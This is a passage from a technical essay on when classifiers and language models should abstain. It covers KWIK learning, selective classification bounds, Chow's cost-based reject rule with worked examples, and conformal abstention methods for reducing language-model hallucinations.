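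Swapping yes and no turns a conjunction into a disjunction, so the method also works for the clinic's form if its hidden list has only "yes" requirements. A KWIK learner could have to abstain more than a million times on that version, while the fast algorithm makes at most 20 mistakes and abstains at most 40 times.

Guarantees of even fewer mistakes allow far more abstentions. In *Learning Disjunctions*, Demaine and Zadimoghaddam developed fast algorithms for this trade-off. A student report by Flemotomos (2018), *The "Knows What It Knows" Learning Model and Extensions*, works through their proof and gives the result as at most n/k mistakes and on the order of k^(4^(k+1)) · n abstentions, for any constant k. For k = 4, the factor multiplying n has more than 600 digits.

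### Training first and answering later

Perfect selective classification, which answers only where the whole version space agrees, bans mistakes for a learner that trains on a batch of examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener worked out how much such a learner can answer. With m training examples, its coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

1 − (1/m)(N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)),

where N is the number of hypotheses or the number of possible inputs, whichever is smaller.

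The proof bounds the chance that the learner ends up with a version space whose members agree on at most a share 1 − ε of inputs. For any one such version space, this requires all m training examples to fall where its members agree, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most 2^N different regions of agreement, so the total chance is at most 2^N(1 − ε)^m, which is in turn at most 2^N e^(−εm). Setting this last expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

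For the ten cut-offs and δ = 0.05, 100 patients are enough for coverage of about 90 percent. With a million hypotheses and at least as many inputs, the same guarantee requires about 6.9 million examples. A learner that always answers needs only 169 examples for an error rate of at most 10 percent with the same confidence, because its standard bound depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

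El-Yaniv and Wiener show that no formula of this kind can be better by more than a constant factor, again using a class in which one input is positive. Suppose a million inputs are equally likely and the learner trains on 250,000 random examples. It will see about 22 percent of the inputs, since some come up more than once. If the positive input isn't among them, the learner must abstain on the other 78 percent, even though a classifier that labels every input negative would be wrong about only one in a million.

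With infinitely many hypotheses, coverage can fall to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the inputs on two arcs that bulge towards each other, like back-to-back brackets, and let the true rule be a straight line between them. However many examples the learner sees, the arcs' curvature lets a line cut off the part of an arc between two neighbouring examples without misclassifying any example. The lines that fit the examples therefore disagree about almost every new point, and the learner must abstain with probability 1. An ordinary learner could pick any line that separates the examples and, given enough examples, would rarely be wrong.

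Less awkward data allow much better results. If the inputs come from a finite mixture of Gaussian distributions (bell curves in several dimensions), El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that coverage for linear classifiers approaches 100 percent as the training set grows. The learner does not need to know which mixture it is. But someone has to judge separately whether the real inputs are of this kind, because the bound assumes that they are.

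### When no hypothesis is right

All these results assume that the true rule is in the class. If it isn't, as with the two instigators in the bar, a KWIK learner can be certain and wrong, however often it has abstained. If the pharmacy has two dangerous combinations, the learner may abstain hundreds of thousands of times before it sees the first, and it then approves the second.

The promise of zero errors is therefore only as credible as the evidence that the class contains the true rule. Balsubramani remarks that a ban on mistakes makes no sense without this condition, called realizability.

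A designer might respond by enlarging the class to allow for exceptions. Zhang and Chaudhuri analyze the case where the true rule matches some hypothesis except on at most l inputs. They construct a problem with a single hypothesis in which any learner allowed fewer than l mistakes may have to abstain without limit, so even one possible exception can make a complete ban on mistakes unworkable. If the learner is allowed k mistakes, where k is at least l, a finite class H requires at most e(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1−l)) mistakes and abstentions in total. For a million hypotheses, one possible exception and two permitted mistakes, this limit is about 8,155. Without exceptions, the corresponding limit on abstentions was 300.

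Another response is to aim only for the best rule in the class. Wiener and El-Yaniv's *Agnostic Selective Classification* describes a learner that does as well as the best rule wherever it answers, and that abstains on a smaller share of inputs as the training set grows. This learner can still be wrong. If the best available cut-off misdiagnoses some patients, the learner may misdiagnose them too, even when all the rules it is still considering agree. The exact method also takes too much computation, so Wiener and El-Yaniv tested an approximation, which consistently did better than the usual method of abstaining near the decision boundary.

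In reinforcement learning, an agent can learn a model of its environment and use it to plan. An efficient KWIK learner for the model leads to an efficient algorithm for the agent. Szita and Szepesvári proved that this still holds in agnostic KWIK learning, where the learner can represent the environment only approximately, although the learning itself may be slower.

### Adversarial inputs among ordinary ones

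Many of the "I don't know" answers in KWIK learning result from the assumption that an adversary chooses every input. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) propose a milder model in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. Genuine inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and an adversary may insert as many others as it likes. The learner isn't told which are which. All mistakes count against the learner, as do abstentions on genuine inputs, but abstentions on inserted inputs do not.

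The difficulty of a class now depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Cut-offs on a continuous scale have a VC dimension of 1, because a single reading can be healthy or ill depending on the cut-off, but no cut-off makes the lower of two readings ill and the higher one healthy. An adversary who controls every input can force endless mistakes or abstentions on this class. In the milder model, Goel and colleagues' learner keeps the total penalty over T rounds to the order of d² log T for a class of VC dimension d, provided it knows the distribution of genuine inputs. For a learner that doesn't know the distribution, they prove a bound on the order of √(T log T) for classes of VC dimension 1. For a million rounds and d = 1, these bounds are about 14 and 3,700, ignoring constant factors.

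*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gives an algorithm that doesn't need to know the distribution and works for every class of finite VC dimension, as long as the adversary fixes its insertions in advance. With one setting, the algorithm makes at most on the order of T^(3/4) mistakes and abstains on at most on the order of d²T^(3/4) genuine inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the adversary can react to the learner's past outputs, the paper has guarantees only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. It leaves open whether a similar guarantee is possible for all classes of finite VC dimension.

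They also proved that a learner without this knowledge must trade mistakes against abstentions. For some class of VC dimension 1 and any α between 0 and 1, an adversary can ensure that the learner either makes at least T^α/32 mistakes on average or abstains on at least T^(1−α)/2 genuine inputs on average. With a million rounds and α = ½, those bounds are about 31 mistakes and 500 abstentions. With α = 0, a learner that never makes a mistake must abstain on an average of at least 500,000 genuine inputs. The milder model therefore lets a learner abstain less if it may make a few mistakes, but a complete ban on mistakes can still force it to abstain in at least half of the rounds.

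Both papers assume that every label, even for an inserted input, is correct and follows a rule in the class. The X-ray of the four-year-old with the malformed vessels would break that assumption, because none of the program's ten labels fitted it. Treating unusual inputs as insertions also means that the learner isn't penalized for answering "I don't know" to them. The lack of a penalty may suit a spam filter, but the child would still have needed a diagnosis.

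### Near-total silence as a standard of care

A general standard of reasonable care cannot be this strict. If a pharmacist needed five minutes for each combination on which the KWIK learner abstained, preventing one mistake could take about 87,000 hours of work. A hospital might consider that if the mistake were likely to kill many people, but a clinic would hardly do so to avoid wrongly turning one person away from a trial. KWIK learning requires the same abstentions in both cases, whereas reasonable care depends on how serious the harm is and how much effort it takes to prevent it.

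The ban can be reasonable when it requires few abstentions. Nine in the blood test, or three in the network of edge costs, might be acceptable in exchange for certainty if there is good reason to trust the hypothesis class. But that trust has to come from outside the learner. A designer who imposes a million abstentions without checking the class may have neglected an easier precaution.

An error made when the surviving hypotheses disagree is therefore avoidable in the strong sense, but it is not necessarily negligent. A careful designer could reasonably accept some of these errors if preventing them all would mean hardly ever answering.

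Counting mistakes does not give a standard of care either. The pharmacy program that always says "safe" has an excellent mistake bound of one, but its one mistake is to approve the only dangerous combination, which is the case the program is needed for.

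## When is the risk of a wrong answer worth taking?

Half a century before KWIK learning, Chow (1957) devised a rule for abstaining that accounts for how serious a mistake would be. He was designing a machine to read printed characters, and he assigned a weight to each kind of error, to rejections and to correct readings. He defined the best system as the one with the lowest expected total weight. In 1970 he studied the trade-off between errors and rejections.

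Suppose a wrong answer costs L, an abstention costs c and a right answer costs nothing. If the classifier's best answer has probability p of being wrong, answering costs pL on average and abstaining costs c. The classifier should therefore answer when pL ≤ c, or equivalently when

p ≤ c/L.

When the two sides are equal, answering and abstaining are both optimal. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so doubling both costs doesn't change which option is better. The Hand formula in American negligence law uses a very similar comparison.

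Chow's rule assumes that abstaining carries a larger penalty than a right answer and a smaller one than a wrong answer. Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, apply the rule to physicists' practice of discarding unwanted measurement results. They point out that with two possible answers, abstaining is pointless once its penalty, c, reaches half the penalty for a wrong answer, L, because a random guess is wrong half the time.

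When some errors are worse than others, the rule needs a more general form. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compute the expected loss of each possible answer, choose the answer with the lowest, and abstain if that loss exceeds c, the loss from abstaining. Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of pneumonia, and the loss is 50 for missing it and 5 for treating a healthy patient. The expected loss is then 5 for answering "healthy" and 4.5 for answering "ill". If a referral has a loss of 3, the classifier should abstain. If a referral has a loss of 6, it should answer "ill", even though that answer has a 90 percent chance of being wrong.

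### One prediction and three pairs of costs

Suppose a program identifies a mushroom in a photograph as a chanterelle, with a 4 percent chance of being wrong. It could instead abstain and pass the photograph to an expert, who charges $5.

| Use of the answer | Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Cost of abstaining (c) | Highest acceptable chance of error (c/L) | Expected cost of answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
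| Captioning a photo archive | $20 | $5 | 25% | $0.80 |
| Recording species in a survey | $250 | $5 | 2% | $10 |
| Deciding whether to eat it | $100,000 | $5 | 0.005% | $4,000 |

The program should answer for the archive and abstain for the other two. If the survey's only expert charged $15, the acceptable risk of a wrong answer for the survey would rise to 6 percent, and the same answer would be justified.

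The program only has to determine which side of the limit p is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With a limit of 20 percent, it makes no difference whether an answer has a 4 or 12 percent chance of being wrong. A rough estimate is therefore enough for the archive. For the dinner, someone would have to show that the program is wrong less than once in 20,000 times, which would take about 60,000 test photographs without an error for 95 percent confidence.

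### KWIK as an unlimited error cost

If L grows without limit while c stays fixed, c/L falls to zero. The program may then answer only when it has no chance of being wrong, which is the KWIK standard when labels are noise-free.

If the penalty for a mistake were finite, the learner in the bar could have answered "no fight" on the second evening, when 21 of its 90 hypotheses predicted a fight. If all 90 were equally likely, that answer had a 23 percent chance of being wrong. Chow's rule allows it if the penalty for abstaining is at least 23 percent of the penalty for a mistake.

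The rule can also allow a mistake that will probably happen. In the pharmacy with one dangerous combination among 1,048,576, suppose that every order of arrival is equally likely and that the program learns the truth about each combination whether or not it abstains. Suppose also that approving the dangerous one is as bad as losing 10,000 hours of a pharmacist's time, or 120,000 five-minute checks. The first combination has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, so the program should approve it. The chance rises as safe combinations are ruled out, and the program should start to abstain when fewer than 120,000 are left. By then, there is an 89 percent chance that it has already approved the dangerous one. But checking every combination until the dangerous one turned up would take about 44,000 hours on average, far more than the 10,000 hours that the mistake is equivalent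 to.

The limit c/L is also zero if there is no penalty for abstaining. Combes and Ferrie note that abstaining on everything is also optimal in that case. KWIK learning excludes that solution because it caps the number of abstentions.

### The risk-coverage curve

A designer who is unsure how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention can still work out the effect of each confidence threshold. The classifier from the first section would get 84 of 100 X-rays right if it had to answer them all. Suppose it abstains first on the X-rays it is least confident about. The last column shows the total penalty if a wrong answer counts ten times as much as an abstention.

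| X-rays answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Needless abstentions | Total cost (L = 10, c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 16% | 0 | 160 |
| 90 | 11 | 12.2% | 5 | 120 |
| 80 | 8 | 10% | 12 | 100 |
| 65 | 4 | 6.2% | 23 | 75 |
| 50 | 2 | 4% | 36 | 70 |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 64 | 80 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. In this example, the risk starts at zero, reaches 4 percent at half coverage and climbs to 16 percent at full coverage. As coverage falls, avoiding each wrong answer means losing more right ones. The first ten abstentions prevent five wrong answers and lose five right ones, but cutting the number of answers from 50 to 20 prevents only two wrong answers and loses 28 right ones.

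With these costs, Chow's limit is 10 percent, and answering 50 X-rays has the lowest cost in the table. The limit applies to each answer separately, while selective risk is an average that includes the easy cases, so a selective risk of exactly 10 percent at 80 X-rays does not justify answering that many. Of the 15 X-rays that the classifier answers at 80 percent coverage but not at 65 percent, it gets four wrong, or 27 percent, so answering them costs more on average than abstaining.

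A hospital might prefer to set a maximum selective risk and classify as many X-rays as possible, or to set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's. The classifier answers when its expected loss on an input is below a threshold and abstains when it is above, although it may have to choose at random at the threshold itself.

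### Threshold faults, estimation faults and expected errors

A wrong answer from a system that follows Chow's rule can have three explanations. Suppose a developer copies the photo archive's limit of 25 percent into an app for people who pick mushrooms to eat. The app correctly estimates a 4 percent chance of error, so it answers, and it calls a poisonous mushroom a chanterelle. The mistake is a threshold fault, because the limit was far too high for the stakes.

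Suppose the archive's own program reports a 4 percent chance of error, but its designers tested it only on pictures from field guides. On ordinary phone photographs, answers with that score are wrong 30 percent of the time. The limit of 25 percent was reasonable, and the program should have abstained because its true error rate was above it. This is an estimation fault, and a test on a few hundred phone photographs would have revealed it.

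Some errors are expected even when the limit suits the stakes and the estimate is correct. Among 1,000 captions that each have a 4 percent chance of error, about 40 will be wrong. Preventing those errors would mean abstaining on all 1,000, which would cost $5,000 instead of $800.

A single wrong caption looks the same in all three cases. An investigator can find a threshold fault by comparing the limit with the costs, without any data about the program's accuracy. Finding an estimation fault requires collecting many answers with the same estimated chance of error and counting the mistakes. If 60 of the 1,000 captions were wrong, chance would be an unlikely explanation. With only 50 captions, two errors would be expected, but five or more would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. A user with few records may therefore be unable to show that the estimate was bad.

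A learner can follow a sound procedure and still make a bad estimate because of an unlucky sample, as happened to the one that saw 72 heads in 185 flips of a fair coin. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) even calls exact knowledge of the probabilities impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class, which offers some protection. For example, if a program is overconfident only about chanterelles, a stricter threshold for chanterelles can compensate.

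Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, examine where such losses come from. They compare a classifier with an ideal one that has the same accuracy at full coverage but ranks every right answer above every wrong one. In the X-ray example, the ideal classifier could answer 84 images without an error. At a coverage of 80 percent it would be right every time, while the real classifier is right 90 percent of the time, so the gap is ten percentage points. Rabanser and Papernot bound this gap by the sum of five terms:

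- Noise, because the input does not fully determine the right answer.
- Approximation error, because the classifier's rules are too simple.
- Ranking error, because the confidence scores put some likely mistakes ahead of likely right answers.
- Sampling error, because the test set is finite.
- Imperfect training and differences between the training data and new data.

Rabanser and Papernot regard only the noise as irreducible. But a designer may reasonably leave some of the other error in place, since a larger model or more data may cost more than the errors it would prevent. Rabanser and Papernot also acknowledge that the terms interact, so it is difficult to attribute the gap to one cause.

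Differences between training data and new data are especially troublesome because they can make the confidence scores wrong as well as the answers. Researchers tested a cancer-detection program on images from a hospital system that had not supplied its training data. In other experiments, they distorted ordinary photographs with increasing severity. As the data moved further from the training set, accuracy fell further below the ideal, and abstaining no longer separated the easy cases from the hard ones. A hospital that moves a program to new equipment without retesting it therefore risks an estimation fault, even if the original estimates were excellent.

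### Learning the rule from data

A neural network usually computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, often serves as the network's confidence. A designer can apply Chow's rule by having the network abstain whenever this number is below 1 − c/L, but only if the number is close to the real probability of being right. A classifier is calibrated if answers given with 96 percent confidence are right 96 percent of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

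Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides all the raw scores by one constant. Rabanser and Papernot found that on images in 100 classes, it improved calibration but barely reduced the gap between their classifiers and the ideal. Rescaling mostly preserves how the inputs rank by confidence, so at a given coverage the classifier answers nearly the same ones. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the ranking.

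A program needs calibration to judge whether its risk of error is acceptable, and ranking to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose it should abstain whenever the chance of error is above 2 percent. If it estimates a 1 percent chance when the true chance is 5 percent, it will answer when it should abstain, and rescaling its scores would correct this. But a program that gives every photograph 96 percent confidence, and is right 96 percent of the time, is perfectly calibrated even though its scores don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

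Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, train a separate function, the rejector, to decide when to abstain. They give an example in which no threshold on the classifier's own score can work, and it can be adapted to the blood test. Suppose patients with readings of 6 to 10 are ill and those with readings of 3 to 5 are healthy, but half of those with readings of 1 or 2 are ill. The classifier uses a cut-off between 5 and 6 and measures its confidence by the distance from the cut-off. Its confidence is high for a reading of 1, where it is wrong half the time, and lowest for readings of 5 and 6, where it is always right. A confidence threshold strict enough to exclude a reading of 1 would exclude every other reading as well. A separate rejector can abstain only on readings below 3.

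The classifier and the rejector learn together, from a loss of 1 for each wrong answer and c for each abstention. Minimizing this loss directly takes too much computation for most kinds of function, so the method minimizes a smoother quantity that is never lower than the loss. Cortes and colleagues compared their method with a standard confidence-based one on seven data sets. With c = 0.25, their method had a lower average loss on six of them, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On the "skin" data set, their method abstained on 5.2 percent of inputs and got 3 percent of the rest wrong, while the confidence-based method abstained on 9.3 percent and got 13.5 percent of the rest wrong.

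A low average loss does not guarantee a useful classifier. On the "liver" data set, the new method abstained on 98 percent of inputs and had an average loss of 0.248. Abstaining on every input would have given a loss of 0.25.

Both methods learn from a batch of labelled examples. In *Online Learning with Abstentions*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017) study a learner that has to decide whether to answer as each input arrives. In each round it follows one of K "experts", each made up of a classifier and a rejector. If that expert answers, the learner sees the correct label and can work out the loss every expert would have incurred. If the expert abstains, the learner incurs a loss of c and sees no label. This is the reverse of KWIK learning, where only an abstention reveals the label. A family doctor who refers a patient and never hears the specialist's diagnosis is in the same position.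 A learner that abstains too readily may never find out that it could have answered correctly.

Their algorithm chooses experts at random and shifts the odds towards those with lower estimated costs. They measure its performance by regret, the difference between its expected total cost and that of the best single expert in hindsight. With errors costing 1, regret over T rounds is at most

√(2(c² + 1) T ln K),

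even if an adversary chooses the inputs and labels. For 100 experts and c = 0.1, the bound is about 305 after 10,000 rounds and 3,050 after a million. The extra cost per round therefore falls from about 3 percent of the cost of an error to 0.3 percent. But the algorithm has to try bad experts to find out that they are bad, and real people may bear the cost of those trials. The guarantee also compares the learner only with the experts it was given. If all of them are overconfident, low regret is compatible with a great many wrong answers.

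### Who sets the costs?

Chow's rule requires values for L and c, which designers usually do not know, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* observes. Franc and colleagues add that the two may be measured in different units, such as injuries and hours of work. Designers can set a target for coverage or selective risk without stating how much worse an error is than an abstention, but the target still implies a ratio. In the X-ray example, answering 80 images gives the lowest total loss in the table only if a wrong diagnosis is between 3.3 and 3.75 times as bad as a referral. A hospital that sets a coverage target of 80 percent acts as if it accepted that ratio, even if no one there has considered it.

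If the same person bears the consequences of both a wrong answer and no answer, that person can reasonably decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Someone picking mushrooms for dinner can decide how much risk a meal is worth, provided the identification app gives a reliable estimate of that risk. Students make a similar choice in exams that deduct marks for wrong answers.

In other cases, errors harm someone other than the person inconvenienced by abstentions. Cortes and colleagues mention a self-driving car that must either keep steering or return control to the driver. Suppose the car identifies an object ahead as a plastic bag, with a 0.1 percent chance that it is a person. Handing over control costs the driver the equivalent of $1 in inconvenience, and hitting a person would do $200 of damage to the car. Counting only these costs, the car should drive on, because the chance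 that the object is a person is below the break-even point of 0.5 percent. If an injury to the pedestrian counts as a further $5 million, the expected cost of driving on rises from 20 cents to about $5,000, and the car should hand over control.

Chow's rule works with either figure for L. If the pedestrian's injury ought to count, a manufacturer that sets L from its customers' costs alone commits a threshold fault even though it follows the rule correctly. The driver's consent to the risk cannot settle whether the injury should count, because the pedestrian did not buy the car and had no say in its settings. A regulator could set the limit instead, or a liability rule could make the manufacturer pay for the injury, which would give it a reason to use the larger figure.

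Some people would object even to the larger figure. It sets the limit at about one in five million, which means accepting one injured pedestrian, on average, to spare drivers five million handovers. Chow's rule adds up losses without regard to who bears them, so a small convenience for enough drivers can always outweigh a serious injury to someone else. Anyone who rejects that trade needs a limit on the risk to each pedestrian, however many handovers that requires.

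## What do conformal guarantees promise about the errors that remain?

A designer who cannot say how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention can instead limit how often the system may be wrong. Conformal abstention uses labelled examples to find the lowest confidence threshold that keeps errors within that limit. It grew out of conformal prediction, a set of statistical methods that Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer described in a 2005 book. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applied conformal abstention to language models, which often produce plausible but wrong answers.

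### From a confidence score to a threshold

The method needs a confidence score for every answer. To compute it, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had a language model answer each question once without randomness and ten more times with some randomness. The same model then judged how many of the ten extra answers agreed with the first. An unsure model tends to give a different answer each time, so few match. But a model that repeats the same mistake every time gets a high score, so the method cannot detect the mistake.

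Suppose a designer has a calibration set of 99 questions with known answers, and wants the model to answer wrongly on at most 5 percent of all questions. The designer runs the model on all 99 and counts the wrong answers at each possible threshold:

| Matches required | Questions answered | Answered and wrong | (Wrong + 1) / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 1 | 2% |
| 9 | 55 | 2 | 3% |
| 8 | 63 | 4 | 5% |
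| 7 | 75 | 8 | 9% |
| 0 | 99 | 20 | 21% |

In general, the designer chooses the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration questions and α is the limit. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the threshold may admit at most four wrong answers, so the designer requires eight matches. From then on, the model answers a new question if at least eight of the ten extra answers match the first, and otherwise abstains.

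The added 1 stands for the new question. Someone who could see the correct answers to all 100 questions, the 99 old ones and the new one, would choose the lowest threshold that admits at most five errors. If each question is equally likely to be the new one, the chance that the new one is among those errors is at most 5 percent. The designer doesn't know the correct answer to the new question, so they assume it is an error, which leaves room for four among the others. The resulting threshold is the same or stricter, and a stricter threshold never adds an error, so the 5 percent limit still holds.

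This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the 100 questions would not change how probable they are. It holds however hard the questions are and however good the confidence score is. It also holds for a finite calibration set, but with fewer than 19 questions, the single assumed error is enough to exceed a 5 percent limit. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tried sets of 10 and 15 questions with that limit, their program abstained on everything.

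### Wrong answers as a share of all questions

The limit applies to the joint error rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions, including those on which the system abstains. Selective risk divides the number of wrong answers by the number of answers given. In the example, with a threshold of eight matches, the system gets 4 of its 63 answers wrong, a selective risk of 6.3 percent.

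The two rates differ more as the system answers fewer questions. A 5 percent limit on the joint rate allows a selective risk of up to 5 percent divided by coverage. A system that answers 20 percent of questions can therefore get a quarter of its answers wrong and still meet the limit, and one that answers 5 percent can get all of them wrong.

A system can even meet a joint limit on answering and being wrong by abstaining at random. If it would be wrong on 25 percent of all questions but answers only a random one in five, it gives wrong answers to 5 percent of all questions. A quarter of the answers it gives are still wrong, the same share as if it never abstained.

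Something close to this happened on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calibrated on 800 questions, tested on 200, and set a joint limit of 10 percent. Using a version of the match score that allows fractions, the program abstained on 65.3 percent of questions and answered 7.1 percent of all questions wrongly. This met the limit, but about 20 percent of the answers it gave were wrong. With a looser limit of 20 percent, it abstained on only 11.5 percent of questions, and about 16 percent of its answers were wrong. Abstaining on far more questions did not make the remaining answers more reliable, though the difference between 16 and 20 percent may be chance, since the test under the stricter limit involved only about 14 wrong answers out of 69.

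The score worked much better on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when somebody could have gone somewhere. With a joint limit of 5 percent, the program answered 67 percent of these puzzles and got about 5 percent of those answers wrong.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that a joint limit is the less useful kind, because users can see whether the system has answered. Users need to know how likely an answer is to be right once they have it.

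But selective risk is harder to control, because a stricter threshold can raise it. If one of ten answers is wrong and a stricter threshold removes five of the right ones, selective risk rises from 10 to 20 percent. The argument about the 100 questions doesn't apply here, because it assumed that a stricter threshold never makes things worse.

### The luck of the calibration set

The 5 percent limit is also an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. Suppose the questions are independent, no two answers have the same score, and the model would be wrong far more than 5 percent of the time if it always answered. Then about 45 percent of calibration sets with 99 questions lead to a true joint error rate above 5 percent, and about one in 20 leads to a rate above 9 percent. Lower rates from the other sets bring the average down to 5 percent. The designer has only one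 calibration set and cannot tell whether it led to a rate above the limit. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is within the limit, the designer could allow only one error among the 99 questions instead of four.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) offers this stronger kind of guarantee for selective risk. ("Alignment" here means agreement with a reference answer.) For each threshold, the method counts the answers given and how many of them are wrong. From these counts it calculates an upper confidence bound, which the true selective risk has at most a probability δ of exceeding. The designer uses the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the limit is unattainable.

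The bound can be far above the observed rate. If 4 of 20 answers are wrong, the observed risk is 20 percent, but the bound for δ = 0.05 is about 40 percent. If all 20 are right, the bound is still 13.9 percent. To certify a single threshold at 5 percent, a designer needs at least 59 answers without an error. That figure uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact calculation for error counts. With the simpler Hoeffding inequality, the designer would need 600.

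Dong and Shinnou tested seven fairly small language models on two sets of questions, and split each set at random into calibration and test halves 100 times. With a limit of 5 percent and Clopper–Pearson bounds, four of the models had these results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test:

| Model | Wrong if it always answers | Splits with a usable threshold | Questions answered | Selective risk |
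|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 100 of 100 | 66.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 100 of 100 | 39.1% | 4.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 14 of 100 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.0% | 0 of 100 | – | – |

The last two columns are averages over the splits that produced a threshold. On those few splits, Vicuna-13B's average selective risk was above the limit. A weak model is most likely to produce a threshold when its calibration set contains unusually few errors, so these thresholds tend to be too loose. The theorem offers little protection against this, because a run without a threshold counts as a success. A method that found no threshold in 95 percent of runs could exceed the limit in all the others and still satisfy the theorem.

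The theorem also does not quite match the experiments. It divides δ by the number of thresholds tried, because each additional threshold is another chance to pass by luck. The experiments use δ undivided, which Dong and Shinnou justify by citing fixed-sequence testing. But that procedure stops at the first threshold that fails, whereas their published algorithm checks every threshold and keeps the loosest one that passes.

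### Choosing how often to answer

Xu and colleagues let the designer set the share of questions to answer instead of the error rate. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 50 percent, the threshold is the 50th lowest uncertainty score. The chance that the model answers a new question is then at least 50 percent and less than 51 percent. A bound on correctness follows from Bayes' rule:

P(right, given that the model answers) ≥ r / (s + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n.

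Here s is the chosen share, c is the number of calibration questions the model got right, and r is a lower bound on the chance that a right answer passes the threshold. Suppose the model gets 66 of the 99 questions right, and 45 of those 66 are among the 50 answers below the threshold. Then r is 45/67, and the formula gives (0.672 / 0.51) × 0.667, or about 88 percent. In the calibration set, 45 of the 50 answers below the threshold, or 90 percent, were right.

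This bound on correctness is less secure than the bound on how often the model answers, because it treats c/n as the model's true accuracy. In fact c/n is only an estimate, and with 99 questions it can easily be five percentage points too high.

Xu and colleagues also designed a new uncertainty score. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers believe that one component of each layer stores much of the model's factual knowledge. The score depends on how much this component contributed to an answer, how far it changed the direction of the model's internal representation, and how that representation compares with those from questions the model had answered correctly. A small separate program learns to combine these measurements with the model's probabilities.

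They tested the score with three small language models on six data sets covering general knowledge, science, arithmetic and common sense. On average, 75.0 percent of the answers given were right, more than with any other score they compared. This is a measured average, not a guaranteed level.

The improvement varied widely between data sets. With one of the models, the new score ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 83 percent of the time on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. Perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer's wording is under the model's own predictions, did so 68 percent of the time. On CommonsenseQA, the figures were 72 percent for the new score and 71 percent for perplexity. The new score also requires many labelled answers, whereas perplexity requires none. Xu and colleagues set aside 80 percent of each data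 set to develop the new score.

### Marking the answers

All these error rates depend on how the answers are marked. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 of the Temporal Sequences answers by hand and found that two automatic methods based on shared words had marked 13 and 45 of them incorrectly. They therefore had the language model compare each answer with the correct one, and they chose a pass mark at which it made only four mistakes. By their analysis, the true error rate could still be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one, so a system that appears to meet a joint limit of 5 percent might have a true joint error rate of 10 percent.

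### Learning from users' feedback

Exchangeability fails when the questions a system receives in use differ from those in its calibration set, as children's X-rays differ from adults'.

In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) drop the assumption of exchangeability and use no calibration set. Their system picks one of 1,000 possible thresholds at random for each question. If it answers, the user gives a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The system then becomes more likely to pick thresholds that would have led to fewer errors or fewer needless abstentions.

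Feedback on a single answer provides information about many thresholds. If an answer with a confidence of 0.8 gets a thumbs-down, the system would have made the same error at any threshold up to 0.8. The guarantee holds even if an adversary watches the system's past behaviour and chooses questions to mislead it.

The guarantee covers selective risk over the whole stream of questions, but it allows the risk to exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks as the number of questions grows. If the system answers half the questions, the excess allowed at 95 percent confidence is about 14 percentage points after 30,000 questions and about 1.4 points after 3 million.

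The results were much better than this worst case. In one simulation, GPT-5.4 answered 15,000 questions about short passages, while a smaller model played the user and another run of that smaller model graded the answers. With a limit of 10 percent, the system got about 11 percent of its answers wrong, compared with about 19 percent when it never abstained.

### Groups with more errors than average

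Lee and colleagues also mixed questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions in a stream of 60,000, again with a limit of 10 percent. About 5 to 7 percent of the answers to TriviaQA questions were wrong, compared with 16 to 21 percent for Natural Questions. When Natural Questions made up a fifth of a steady stream, GPT-5.4's overall selective risk was 7 percent, within the limit. But a user who asked only questions like those in Natural Questions would have received wrong answers at well above the permitted rate. Lee and colleagues point out that their guarantee applies to the whole stream, not to each data set.

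A designer who knows the groups in advance can calibrate a separate threshold for each. This takes more labelled examples, since a joint limit of 5 percent needs at least 19 per group, or 380 for 20 groups. The separate guarantees cover only the groups the designer defined.

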